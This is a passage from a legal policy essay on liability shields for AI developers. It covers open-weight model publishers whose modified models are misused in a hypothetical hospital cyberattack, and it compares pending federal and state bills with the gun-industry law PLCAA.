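If the damage was large enough, the plaintiffs would have to prove recklessness. That would give developers another reason not to test their models, because recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that had never measured its model's hacking ability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind.

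An Illinois statute would protect the developer only where Illinois law governed the claim. Some of the dozens of affected hospitals would probably be in other states and would sue there. A developer whose weights anyone can download would therefore get much less protection from a state law than from a federal one like PLCAA.

The AI LEAD Act would give the families a much better case. They would not have to persuade a judge that software is a product, because the bill treats AI systems as products. Its definition probably covers weights, even though they need other software to run, because it includes data systems and tools. The bill also counts the choice of training data as part of a product's design, so the families could argue that removing hacking material from the data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, was a reasonable alternative design.

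The developer would reply that the attacker had changed its product. Under the AI LEAD Act, a modification excuses a developer from strict liability only if the modification alone caused the harm and the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer can easily anticipate that someone will remove a model's safeguards. The model's hacking ability also contributed to the attack, so the modification was probably not the only cause.

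The families would still have difficulty proving causation. They could show a defect by proving that another design would have reduced the risk, but they would also have to show that the defect was a proximate cause of the deaths. The developer could argue that filtering would not have stopped the attack.

The hospitals themselves might not be able to sue under the bill, because the clause that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. However, the bill defines harm to include financial injury, and its headings refer to harm to businesses. A court might read "individual" to include a company, or Congress might correct the wording. Otherwise the hospitals would have to rely on state law, which the bill leaves in place where the two don't conflict.

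### The case for and against a shield

Supporters of immunity say that the person who commits the crime should be held responsible for it. Congress took much the same view of gun crime in 2005. The principle is appealing, but it offers no remedy to a hospital whose attacker can't be found. It also doesn't justify freeing a careless developer from liability.

One argument for immunity is that the cost of liability hinders innovation. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability impedes the responsible use of AI in the professions. OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Legal bills would be hardest on an open-weight publisher, which earns no money from most downloads to help pay them.

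Liability could therefore push developers towards closed services, leaving the largest companies with fewer competitors and Chinese models with more of the market for open models. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed a bill to strengthen American open models by directing the Commerce Department to identify barriers to their adoption (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Fear of lawsuits could well be one of those barriers. But an immunity for frontier developers, like the one in SB 3444, would mostly help companies that can already afford lawyers. A university laboratory that adapts a small model would need an immunity written for developers of its size.

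Congress also had more evidence of ruinous litigation in 2005 than exists for AI today, since hardly any suits so far concern crimes that strangers committed using published weights. Supporters of immunity could answer that a developer must decide whether to publish before it knows how courts will treat such suits, and can't reverse the decision if the suits go badly.

Critics mainly object that a shield would make developers less careful. Gabriel Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", because a developer would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. How much less careful developers would be depends on how well the courts would otherwise work. In the earlier example, a $5 million precaution halves a 1% risk of the $2 billion attack. If courts always held careless developers liable and always cleared careful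 ones, a company worth $2 billion would save $20 million by taking the precaution. SB 3444 would remove that incentive completely unless skipping the precaution was reckless. But if only one claim in five succeeded and the precaution brought no advantage in court, it would save the company just $2 million, so the company would skip it with or without the shield.

By the same reasoning, Ball's exchange is weak when developers face little liability, because immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes. If only one claim in five succeeds, even the company worth $2 billion expects to lose just $4 million, so it would not pay for a $5 million safety programme to get the immunity. Savings on legal fees or the trust of customters might make the programme worthwhile. Otherwise, developers would seek voluntary certification only if the courts or legislature first made the threat of liability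 more serious.

Any of these shields would leave victims without compensation for the claims it covered, whatever its effect on incentives. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for auditors uses the definition of wilful misconduct in a 2005 law that protects companies supplying drugs and vaccines in an emergency. That law also created a fund for people whom those products seriously injure, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the RISE Act creates one. A legislature that wanted to protect open developers without leaving hospitals to bear the loss could pair the shield with a fund and charge large developers for it. The fund would make an individual developer more careful only if that developer's contribution depended on the risks it took.

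### Writing an exception that states cannot widen

Because Congress did not limit PLCAA's predicate exception to existing or federal laws, New York could use section 898 to create new duties whose knowing breach could satisfy it. An AI shield with a similar exception would encourage other states to do the same. A state might require AI developers to use "reasonable controls" before releasing weights, and victims could then sue over any knowing breach. The meaning of "knowingly" is unsettled under section 898, and the same question would arise under the AI law.

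Congress could prevent this by excepting only violations of federal statutes, or by listing the state laws that count. But a broad federal duty could weaken the immunity just as much. If Congress enacted the duty of care that the Senate negotiators discussed and also excepted developers who knowingly broke federal safety law, many suits over catastrophic misuse would become disputes about that duty.

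The RISE Act avoids the problem by having no predicate exception. It blocks all state-law claims over the errors it covers, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. A suit like the Sandy Hook families' case, which relied on a state law against unfair marketing, would fail unless the plaintiffs could show that the developer knowingly misled people. States could not widen this exception much by passing new statutes.

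The FRONTIER Act and the White House framework would preserve general laws and limit laws aimed at AI. That is almost the opposite of the Second Circuit's reading of PLCAA, under which a statute that names the gun industry qualifies for the exception and a general nuisance law does not. States that wanted to hold AI developers liable would have a reason to avoid mentioning AI in their laws. A legislature could, for instance, impose a duty of care on anyone who distributes a tool capable of disabling a hospital, and courts would have to decide whether that counted as a general law.

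Congress might have good reason to let states add duties for AI developers. In the Mexico case, Justice Jackson thought Congress had meant to leave the gun industry's duties to elected bodies, and a Congress unsure how dangerous open models will become might deliberately leave states the same freedom. Developers would then face different rules in different states, and someone who publishes weights for anyone to download can't easily keep them out of the state with the strictest rules.
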